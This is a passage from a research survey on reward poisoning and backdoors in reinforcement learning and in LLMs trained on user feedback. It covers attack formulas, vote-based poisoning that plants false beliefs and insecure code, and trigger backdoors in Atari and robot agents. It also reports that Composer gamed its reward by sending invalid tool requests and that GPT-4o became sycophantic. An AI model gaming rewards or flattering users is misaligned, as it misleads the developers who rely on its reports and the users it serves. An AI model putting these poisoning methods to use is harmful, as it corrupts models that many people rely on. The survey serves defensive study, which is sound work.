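Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on eight control tasks with six deep learning algorithms, altering between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. In most cases, at least one attack left the agent with a much worse policy, even though the researchers judged each agent by the best policy it found at any time during training. The exceptions included one algorithm that learned to land a simulated spacecraft despite the attacks. Each change to a reward was larger than the difference between the best and worst possible average reward per step, so a check for unusual values might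 catch the altered rewards.

These attacks only make an agent perform badly. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that teaches it a chosen policy, π†, by replacing the true reward R with

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − Δ d(a, π†(s))

The distance d is 0 when the agent takes the target action. If the actions are separate choices, such as left and right, d is 1 for any other action. If they are continuous, such as the force on a joint, d grows in proportion to the difference between the agent's action and the target, so the penalty is smaller for actions closer to the target. The paper calls this the adaptive target attack, but it is non-adaptive in the sense used above, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

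As in the bandit, the attacker has to alter less when the agent learns quickly, because the agent soon takes the target action most of the time. In tests with a car that must climb a hill and a simulated running robot, agents learned to act much like the target policy if Δ was large enough. If Δ was too small, some agents behaved almost as if nobody had attacked them. Rewarding the target action as well as penalising the others required far more tampering, because the attacker had to alter every reward.

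### Rewards that arrive late

An attacker can mislead a learner without falsifying any reward. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) consider an intruder who controls the scheduler, the software that decides when a robot's programs run. The intruder can delay or drop a reward but can't change its value.

Q-learning attaches each reward to the state and action recorded at the same step. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers a box, and the +1 arrives eight steps later, while the robot is driving away from the packing station. The robot then credits the +1 to driving away and records no reward for the delivery.

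In Pong and Breakout, an attacker who could delay rewards by up to eight steps almost entirely prevented the agent from learning. The agent's score stayed near the minimum of −21 in Pong and near zero in Breakout. Two simple attacks, delaying every reward by eight steps and delivering stored rewards in random order, worked about as well as a trained attacker. This suggests that an ordinary timing fault could do similar damage.

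Sarkar and colleagues also attacked agents that had already learned to play well and were still training. The agents' scores fell rapidly, so starting with a good policy gave them little lasting protection.

Teaching the agent a particular behaviour, staying still in situations where it would normally move, was harder. The trained attacker did this much better than random delays, but it had to read the learner's Q-network from memory. A simple rule also worked well, delivering the highest stored reward when the agent preferred to stay still in those situations and the lowest when it preferred to move.

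Time stamps can reveal when rewards arrive out of order, but an attacker can still delay the whole sequence or drop some rewards. In Pong, that was enough to keep the score near −20. The learner needs each reward to arrive with the right step, and Sarkar and colleagues expect that guaranteeing this will often require hardware support.

### When the learner's features protect it

So far the cost of an attack has depended on the learner and on the limits of the attacker. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, show that some problems are expensive to attack even when the learner has no special defence. Their result concerns linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of d numbers, called features, describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features:

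r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Here φ(s, a) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights, which can change between steps of an episode. The next-state probabilities are also linear in the features, so the best policy's Q-values are too.

A learner that uses features applies what it learns about one action to others with similar features, which can hinder an attacker. Suppose a recommender describes articles by their share of sport and politics. A sports article earns an average reward of 0.8, a political one 0.4, and an even mix of the two 0.6. The attacker wants the recommender to choose the mixed article every time.

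This recommender predicts the mixed article's reward as the average of the other two, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it comes from. If the attacker lowers the sports article's reward to 0.4 while the mixed article still earns 0.6, the recommender's estimate for the politics article must be 0.8. The best the attacker can achieve is a three-way tie at 0.6. If the recommender kept a separate average for each article, the attacker would only need to lower the sports article's reward below 0.6.

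The political article is an easier target. The attacker can lower the value of sport to 0 and leave politics at 0.4. The mixed article then seems to be worth 0.2, which is 0.2 less than the political article.

### The test for an attackable problem

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem. It looks for false weights θ† that give the target policy π† the largest possible lead, ε, under these conditions:

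- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ
- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the Q-value under the false rewards. The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach. The first requires the target action to be better than every alternative by at least ε. The second keeps the true reward for the target action, so the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

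Let ε* be the largest lead that satisfies the conditions. If ε* is positive, the attacker can give the agent the false rewards whenever it departs from the target policy. The agent then faces a consistent problem in which the target policy is best. A no-regret learner, whose average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, departs from the target policy in a vanishing share of episodes. Each false reward has a limited size, so their total size grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T.

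If ε* is zero or negative, the problem is intrinsically robust to that target policy. If an attack could succeed with little total change to the rewards, the agent would follow the target policy in nearly every episode and mostly receive true rewards there. Its estimates would then give a set of false weights that satisfies the conditions, which the test has already ruled out. The attacker therefore has to keep falsifying rewards throughout, and the total change grows in proportion to T.

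A positive ε* means that the attack works against every no-regret learner. The proof of robustness shows only that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists attacks that make small total changes to the rewards, so other learners might still be vulnerable on the same problem. A problem can also be robust to one target policy and attackable for another, as with the mixed and political articles.

If the features simply give every state and action its own entry, the agent learns about each one separately. In that case, replacing the limit on the weights with a limit Δ on each false reward leads back to the threshold Δ₃:

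ε* = [2/(1 + γ)] (Δ − Δ₃)

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can estimate them first. Under additional assumptions about the learner and the data, the total tampering this black-box attack needs grows no faster than about T to the power of 3/4, where T is the number of episodes. With sixteen times as many episodes, this limit is about eight times as high.

### Does the test work for deep learning?

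Few real tasks are linear in any obvious set of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore trained a network to find features that make a task approximately linear, and applied the test to the learned version. They used three simulated tasks: a running robot, a car in a valley and a pendulum. Training is partly random, so the test could classify the same task as attackable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 versions for each result and attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

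| Task | Predicted attackable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: attacker's goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car in a valley | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The attacker's cost grew as predicted in every version classed as attackable and in 92% to 95% of those classed as robust. The test is therefore a good predictor for these learned linear versions, but the attacker still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of those classed as robust.

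The evidence for the original tasks is much weaker. The paper extends its predictions to them in its conclusion, but its theoretical section notes that there may be no guarantee for these environments, which are often non-linear. The results support that caution more than the conclusion. If the same task can receive both verdicts, the verdict applies to the learned features rather than to the task. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas an ordinary deep learner keeps changing its internal features while it trains.

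### False rewards and frozen weights

Sasnauskas and colleagues measured how much false rewards can mislead the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a network trained on many tasks with known best actions. In a new task, its weights stay the same, and it learns from a record of past rewards in its input. The record starts empty, and DPT adds to it after every step.

The main test used bandits with five options, whose average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 500 steps, a learner that picked at random would have a regret of about 167. DPT had a regret of 11.5 with unaltered rewards. When the attacker could alter a random 40% of the rewards by adding an amount it chose for each option, DPT's regret rose to 59.4.

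The attack is severe, because lowering 40% of an option's rewards by 1.5 reduces its average by 0.6, more than half the range of the true means. But it harmed conventional bandit algorithms even more than DPT, so DPT's vulnerability did not come from learning without weight changes.

DPT's reward also fell in a small grid world with two goals, from 307 to 144, when the attacker could alter 40% of the rewards. The better goal gave a reward of 2 per step and the other gave 1. Clearing the record ends the attack, because the attack doesn't change the network.

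### Corruption-robust algorithms

A corruption-robust algorithm limits how much regret an attacker can cause with a given amount of tampering. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced one for bandits. It defines the total corruption, C, as the largest change the attacker prepares for any option in each round, summed over all rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance. Its regret grows in proportion to C, apart from factors that depend on the number of options, the gaps between them and the logarithm of the number of rounds. When nobody attacks, the protection adds roughly one logarithmic factor to the regret.

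Some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable. In the earlier example, the two options have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. If an attacker lowers the better option's reward by 0.3 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, C is 300. The options then look identical during this period, provided the noise is the same for both. A learner with no reason to prefer either will choose the worse one about 500 times and lose about 150 in reward, half of C. It could avoid this loss by favouring the first option, but then it would lose more whenever the second was better.

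This guarantee is compatible with Liu and Shroff's conclusion that no good bandit algorithm can withstand their attack, because the two papers assume different attackers. Lykouris and colleagues' attacker has to prepare its changes for all options before the learner chooses, while Liu and Shroff's sees the choice first. In the first bandit example, an attacker who saw each choice changed the rewards by a total of 100 and made the learner lose 2,940. An attacker who has to commit in advance would need to prepare a cut of 0.5 in all 10,000 rounds, which gives a C of 5,000, and a regret of 2,940 is within the guarantee for that C.

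The stronger attacker is the better model for many online systems, since a fake user sees a recommendation before responding to it. But a fake user usually controls only some of the feedback, and each response can add at most one click. If an attacker controls a share q of all responses, it can reduce a true click rate of 0.8 to 0.8(1 − q) and raise one of 0.5 to 0.5(1 − q) + q. The less popular option then appears better only if q is above about 23%. Limiting the share of feedback that any one party can supply may therefore protect a recommender with clear gaps between its options, but it does little when two options are almost equally popular.

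Algorithms for this kind of attacker assume a limit on the share of rewards that are false. One of them, crUCB, replaces each option's average in UCB with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues compared crUCB with their own method and with robust Thompson sampling, which adds an allowance for corruption to ordinary Thompson sampling. The table shows the regret over 500 steps, with 40% of the rewards open to attack. In the third column, each attacker trained against the algorithm in its row.

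| Algorithm | Honest rewards | Trained attacker | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |

The two robust algorithms lost little performance when the rewards were uncorrupted, but they also gave little protection against a trained attacker. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantees allow regret to grow with the corruption, and the corruption here was heavy enough to permit a large loss. The comparison did not include Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm. According to Sasnauskas and colleagues, many of the theoretical algorithms have no practical implementation.

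Their own defence trains DPT together with a population of attackers. In each round, the attackers learn to do more damage, and DPT learns to find the best action from the falsified record. This training helped greatly against trained attackers, but the network had the highest regret of all six under random changes. It also has no proven limit on its losses.

An attacker of a kind the network had not been trained against could undo most of the benefit. When an attacker adjusted its false rewards based on what had happened so far, the network's regret rose to 88. Training against such attackers reduced this to 37, but raised the regret with true rewards from about 14 to 21. The method also needs the correct action for every training task. When 30% of these actions were replaced with the second-best option, the regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

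In the grid world, adversarial training raised DPT's reward under attack from 144 to between 239 and 268, depending on which algorithm the attacker had trained against. Without an attack, it lowered the reward from 307 to 267. Natural policy gradient, a conventional algorithm, earned nearly as much under attack, 228 to 244, but it first needed 100 episodes of practice in each new grid.

Few robust algorithms for deep reinforcement learning come with guarantees. Xu and colleagues note that the robust algorithms for bandits and small tables of states don't carry over to it. They describe one algorithm that has a guarantee for a simplified version of deep reinforcement learning, under strong assumptions. Its developers also tested it on real deep learning tasks, but they used an attack that reverses rewards, which Xu and colleagues found to be weak.

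## User feedback as a route into later versions of a model

Most of the experiments with false rewards used small learners in simulations. But some companies now train the language models in their products on ordinary users' reactions, so anyone with an account can supply a small part of the reward. A hostile user could try to change how later versions behave for everyone else.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

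Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in programming agent, Composer. In March 2026, the company described how it trains Composer on the work the agent does for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes five steps in each training cycle.

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor's software turns these interactions into rewards. They amount to billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
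3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit the rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version, and the next cycle begins.

A cycle takes about five hours, so the rewards come from the version in training or one very close to it. Each update needs a large batch of rewards because they are still noisy.

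Cursor ran an A/B test, giving each version of its agent to a different group of users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

The training also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had originally discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

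The other case involved a reward for edits. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking can't persist for long in real use, because users who want their work done will object. This protection depends on honest users, and someone who deliberately approves bad work weakens it.

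Cursor first used this approach on Cursor Tab, its code completion tool. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show only suggestions that users have at least a 25% chance of accepting. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

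### Loops at other companies

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. Meta has described two systems that also learn from users, but in slower cycles.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on this reward received 28% more Love reactions than the version without it. That version also started ending conversations unnecessarily, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

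Users have less influence on Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. The main reward is based on trained annotators' judgements. Two user signals, a thumbs-up and continuing the chat within ten minutes, only help to select training examples. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering and consider it an open question how to use them well as rewards.

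A company can also use feedback without turning each reaction into a reward. Cognition announces in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it is giving a coding model to a small group of users and will use their comments to tune its behaviour, which developers can do by hand.

### Unwanted behaviour without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy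 in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

There was no sign of an attack, but the episode suggests that votes can influence a product that 500 million people used every week. It doesn't show how much influence votes have on their own, because the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past chats.

A reward can also affect behaviour outside the setting where the developer applies it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality whose reward tended to favour responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

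OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later training, which can reinforce a habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5.

This reward came from OpenAI, not from users. The episode is still relevant to attacks through ratings, because an attacker also rewards a behaviour in unusual conversations and needs it to appear in ordinary ones.

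### Teaching a model falsehoods with votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. Earlier research on poisoning this feedback usually let the attacker write the responses as well as rate them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to what an ordinary user can do, which is to write prompts and vote on the model's responses. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

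The attacker first has to get the model to produce a false statement to upvote, but upvotes can't make the statement more likely if the model already produces it every time. Hillel and colleagues therefore used requests that made the model about equally likely to give a false answer or a normal one. They then simulated a user who upvotes the false answers and downvotes the normal ones. The attack succeeds if the model, after training on these votes, also gives the false answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

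The researchers tested the requests on two small open models with about 7 billion weights each. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, gave it 43% of the time, but nobody trained GPT-5 on the votes.

The main results are for Zephyr, which the researchers trained on 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public collection of rated responses. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

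To find an upper bound, Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker privileged access to the training data. Unlike an ordinary user, this attacker could pair ordinary questions directly with false answers. After training, the model chose the false answer on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of open-ended ones.

The next table shows what the votes of an ordinary user achieved, again with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000.

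| What the attacker wanted | False or insecure choice before | After | Open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Back to normal answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Back to normal answers |
| Insecure program code | – | 53% | 60% insecure |

The attack on the invented animal reached 65% when the attacker's requests included the question it wanted to influence, and 51% when they didn't. In the code test, the model learned to turn off a check that a program is connected to the genuine website. The 53% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the 60% in open-ended tasks is more informative.

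The multiple-choice results overstate the danger of false facts, since people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. In open-ended tests, the model kept giving its usual answers about the animal and the news, even with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

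Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to override what it knows. Insecure code fits this explanation because the model had seen both secure and insecure ways of writing the program. Insecure code may also be the more serious threat, since the program works normally and its user may never notice the missing check.

The effect also depended on the training method. The researchers repeated the test on invented facts using DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They describe the results as comparable to those with KTO, but they reported an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

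### Do honest users dilute hostile ones?

A few hundred hostile votes would be a tiny share of the feedback on a popular product, but honest votes can cancel them out only if both concern the same behaviour.

Suppose users of a code completion tool accept a certain type of suggestion 30% of the time, just above the 25% threshold in the simplified Cursor Tab reward. Hostile accounts that reject every such suggestion must supply more than a sixth of the responses to bring the acceptance rate below 25%. For a common type of suggestion, that would take a very large number of accounts, because every honest user also gives feedback on the behaviour under attack, which dilutes the hostile responses.

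Hillel and colleagues tested whether unrelated feedback would dilute the attack by mixing 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They explain that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while votes on other subjects don't push it back.

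Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attack with 100 documents failed.

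Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated data. For every poisoned example, they included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if large numbers of honest examples directly contradicted the poisoned ones. The researchers also wrote the training text themselves, which someone who only votes can't do.

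An attacker can avoid most opposing votes by choosing an obscure subject. Suppose 200 hostile votes support a false claim about a small company. Millions of votes on recipes and homework don't offset them. If people rate one response in 1,000, it takes 200,000 responses about that company to collect 200 honest votes, and those users can vote against the claim only if the model shows it to them.

Meta's users left Love reactions on roughly one in 1,000 messages. An attacker who leaves one on every message therefore leaves about as many as 1,000 typical users who each send the same number of messages. Han and colleagues also raised the share of messages with Love reactions in their training data to 10%, which increased the weight of each one relative to messages without a reaction more than 100-fold.

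Other research on preference data gives mixed evidence about how much of it an attacker must poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which 0.5% poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add examples may need a large number of them. Less theory exists for preferences than for numerical rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that a preference affects the learned policy less directly, so its effect is harder to predict.

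### From small test models to products

Hillel and colleagues trained their models directly on the votes, with no other goal except staying close to the original model. In a product, votes usually compete with other rewards. Han and colleagues' most aggressive version gave the Love reward a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, or 23% of the total.

The votes also reached Meta's chatbot only through a reward model trained on a million examples, of which 100,000 had Love reactions. If 200 of those had been hostile, they would have made up 0.02% of all the examples, far below the 1% in Hillel and colleagues' test with 10,000 ordinary examples. For the attack to work, the reward model would have had to learn the attacker's preference from those 200 examples and apply it to new responses.

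A reward model may not block falsehoods, though. Han and colleagues found that theirs was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. The spread of goodbyes and goblins also shows how readily a model can pick up an accidental preference from a reward and carry it into other conversations.

The experiments therefore undermine the assumption that a large volume of honest feedback is enough protection. They don't show that a few hundred votes could change a model like ChatGPT. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. They have told major providers about the attack.

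### The public record of real attacks

The published accounts from Cursor, Meta and OpenAI don't describe any attacks of this kind. The failures they report came from honest users or the companies' own rewards. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but don't describe a campaign. *AI Integrity* (2026) explains how attackers could elicit biased responses and reward them with thumbs-up votes, but presents this only as a possibility.

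The lack of published attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company might not notice a small attack, or might notice it and not publish it. A successful attack could also look like an ordinary quirk. OpenAI took months to explain the goblins, even with full access to its training data.

The best-known precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. In some of the messages, Tay was only repeating text at users' request. The case shows that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, but Microsoft didn't document Tay as a reinforcement learning system, so the case isn't evidence of an attack through rewards.

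### Filtering and limits per user

Before training, Nie and colleagues remove private and unsafe material from user conversations, then use a language model to find prompts with similar meanings and discard most of the near-duplicates. They also limit each AI character to 3% of the conversations. They designed these steps to improve the quality and variety of the data, but removing near-duplicates could also stop an attacker who sends hundreds of similar requests. Hillel and colleagues found that varied wording made their attack slightly more effective in open-ended tests, so an attacker already has a reason to avoid exact repetition. They didn't test whether a filter based on meaning would catch the variations.

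Filtering by content is harder. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is right. Removing such examples with a simple safety classifier helped only a little. They eventually kept even adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. That reward penalises unsafe responses, but it might not penalise false financial news.

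A filter for a specific behaviour works only after someone has identified the behaviour. Once OpenAI knew about the goblins, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words from its training data. Even this simple filter needed care, because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. *SAFER* lists several more general methods for cleaning preference data, but one of the attacks it cites got past conventional defences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a remaining gap in research on protecting models that learn from stored preferences against attackers with a specific target policy.

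A developer can limit votes per user without knowing what the attacker wants. If each account could contribute at most five votes to a training round, the 100 poisoned examples in the dilution test would take 20 accounts instead of one. The limit gives more protection when accounts are harder to open, so it would help a product with paid subscriptions more than one that anyone can use with a new email address. The limit also discards honest feedback from the most active users. Nie and colleagues' limit of 3% per character is not a substitute, because one person can talk to many characters.

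Developers can also reduce the influence of all user votes, as Nie and colleagues do by relying mainly on trained annotators. The model then learns less from its users, which defeats part of the purpose of collecting their feedback.

### Testing before release

Cursor tests every new version before release, but a test reveals only the problems it measures. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed after the attack, so a company that checked only general ability would have released the poisoned model.

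OpenAI's tests before the sycophantic update had a similar gap. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the evaluation and A/B results. It has since added such tests and agreed to block a release over concerns about behaviour, even if A/B tests go well.

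An A/B test is a particularly weak check on a model trained on votes, because it may measure success by the same kind of votes. Users who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in the test too, and hostile accounts could vote in both.

User feedback is more informative when compared with an independent source. The twelfth version of Meta's character model seemed much better than the previous one when tested on user conversations, where a reward model preferred its responses 70.7% of the time. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, one of the two main measures of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two preference figures as a warning, and they aim to keep both below 65%.

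This check could also reveal a large campaign by hostile users, who have no access to the internal data. But the check averages over many conversations, so a false claim about one small company would hardly affect the result. To find a targeted attack, a developer could look for subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the votes, then test the new model on those subjects.

### Rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could respond this quickly because the problem was obvious to many users and the company still had an earlier version that worked.

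A subtler change can outlast several versions. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model picked up the habit even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

Faster training makes it harder to decide which earlier version to restore after an attack. A company that releases a version every five hours and takes three days to notice a problem will have released about 14 more versions by then. It may have to discard three days of legitimate improvements to remove the effects of the attack, although it can also release a correction within hours.

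Restoring old weights leaves the hostile votes in the logs, so before training the next version, the company also has to delete those votes and check whether any newer training data includes responses from the affected models.

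## Deployment-phase and training-time attacks compared

Hostile ratings can affect a model's training only after the product has users. Most training-time attackers start before the first release. They need access to something the developer trains with, but may have little left to do once the agent is deployed.

### Ways to corrupt training

The crudest attack keeps the agent from learning its task. Demontis and colleagues describe work by Majadas and colleagues in which an attacker who knows nothing about the policy occasionally reverses the sign of the reward, so that a success counts as a failure. Agents that explored less were harder to disrupt. A developer would probably notice a warehouse robot that never learned to deliver boxes, so this attack is more likely to delay a release than to corrupt one.

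An attacker who wants the agent to be deployed can instead teach it a target policy. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) analyses attacks that do this by falsifying the rewards or changing how the training environment responds to actions. For example, someone with access to the warehouse simulator could fill the left aisle with slow traffic, and the robot would learn to turn right at the junction. If its weights were then frozen, it would also turn right in the real warehouse, even though the left aisle there is clear.

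False observations, the usual tool against frozen agents, also work during training. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, study an attacker who picks a random relabelling of the states before training and applies it to everything the agent sees. The agent learns a consistent but false account of what its actions do. If the attacker always used the same relabelling, an agent that knew about it could reverse it. Against a random one, the agent's average loss is at least

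ε × Pₑ

Here ε is the least the agent can lose by following the wrong policy, and Pₑ is the chance that even the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong. If there are two equally likely environments and the observations don't help tell them apart, Pₑ is 1/2. The bound assumes that each possible environment has a different best policy. It also assumes that the agent learns under attack and then stops learning. An agent that kept learning from accurate readings after release might correct its mistake.

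### TrojDRL and the first backdoors

A backdoored agent behaves normally until someone presents the trigger. In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted what they believed were the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents, using six Atari games.

The attacker had access to the training process and added a small patch to the corner of 20,000 of the 80 million images, or 0.025%. For half of the patched images, the attacker forced the agent to take the target action and gave it a high reward, and for the other half, forced a different action and gave a low reward. The network learned that the target action was best whenever the patch was present. A weaker attacker, who could not force actions, set the reward according to the action the agent chose.

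In Breakout, the backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive images with the patch, or 26 with the weaker attacker, while a normal agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 images and the normal agent 613, a small difference given how much individual games varied.

The low percentage is a poor measure of how hard the attack would be. The attacker altered few images but needed control over the agent's observations and rewards during training. Kiourti and colleagues had in mind a company that outsources training to a dishonest provider, or one that trains its agent in an environment someone else has tampered with.

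They also tried a defence from image classification that looks for a separate cluster of poisoned examples in the network's internal activity. It failed, partly because there were so few poisoned images. Even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images, the poisoned ones fell inside a cluster of clean ones. The defence depends on a clean network having a single reason for each answer, but a game-playing agent may move left for several different reasons.

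### A printed trigger for a real robot

In an Atari game, the attacker can control everything the agent sees. A mobile robot may combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A printed patch on the floor changes only the camera image, so the policy receives the same trigger alongside many different lidar readings. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could still work under these conditions.

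The policies were trained in a simulator, with 5% of the training steps altered, and then run on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a room with fixed obstacles. The table compares this method with three earlier ones.

| Backdoor method | Reached the goal without the patch | Made the attacker's chosen move at the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
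| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| New method | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The new method trains the policy on a family of related patches and places them at the steps where the choice of action matters most. The attack's success rate fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and to 51.6% when the steps were chosen at random. Altering 15% of the steps raised the rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of normal runs, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

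Huang, Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert patches into the training data. But their procedure also adds training updates that push the policy towards the attacker's chosen move, which requires control of the training code. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a malicious insider or training provider than about someone who only contributes data.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *State Backdoor* (2026) poisons 10% of recordings of real robot arms doing five tasks, such as opening a drawer. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents backdoors meant to persist through later fine-tuning. These models often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the results may not apply to agents that learn from rewards.

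### Honest training that strengthens a backdoor

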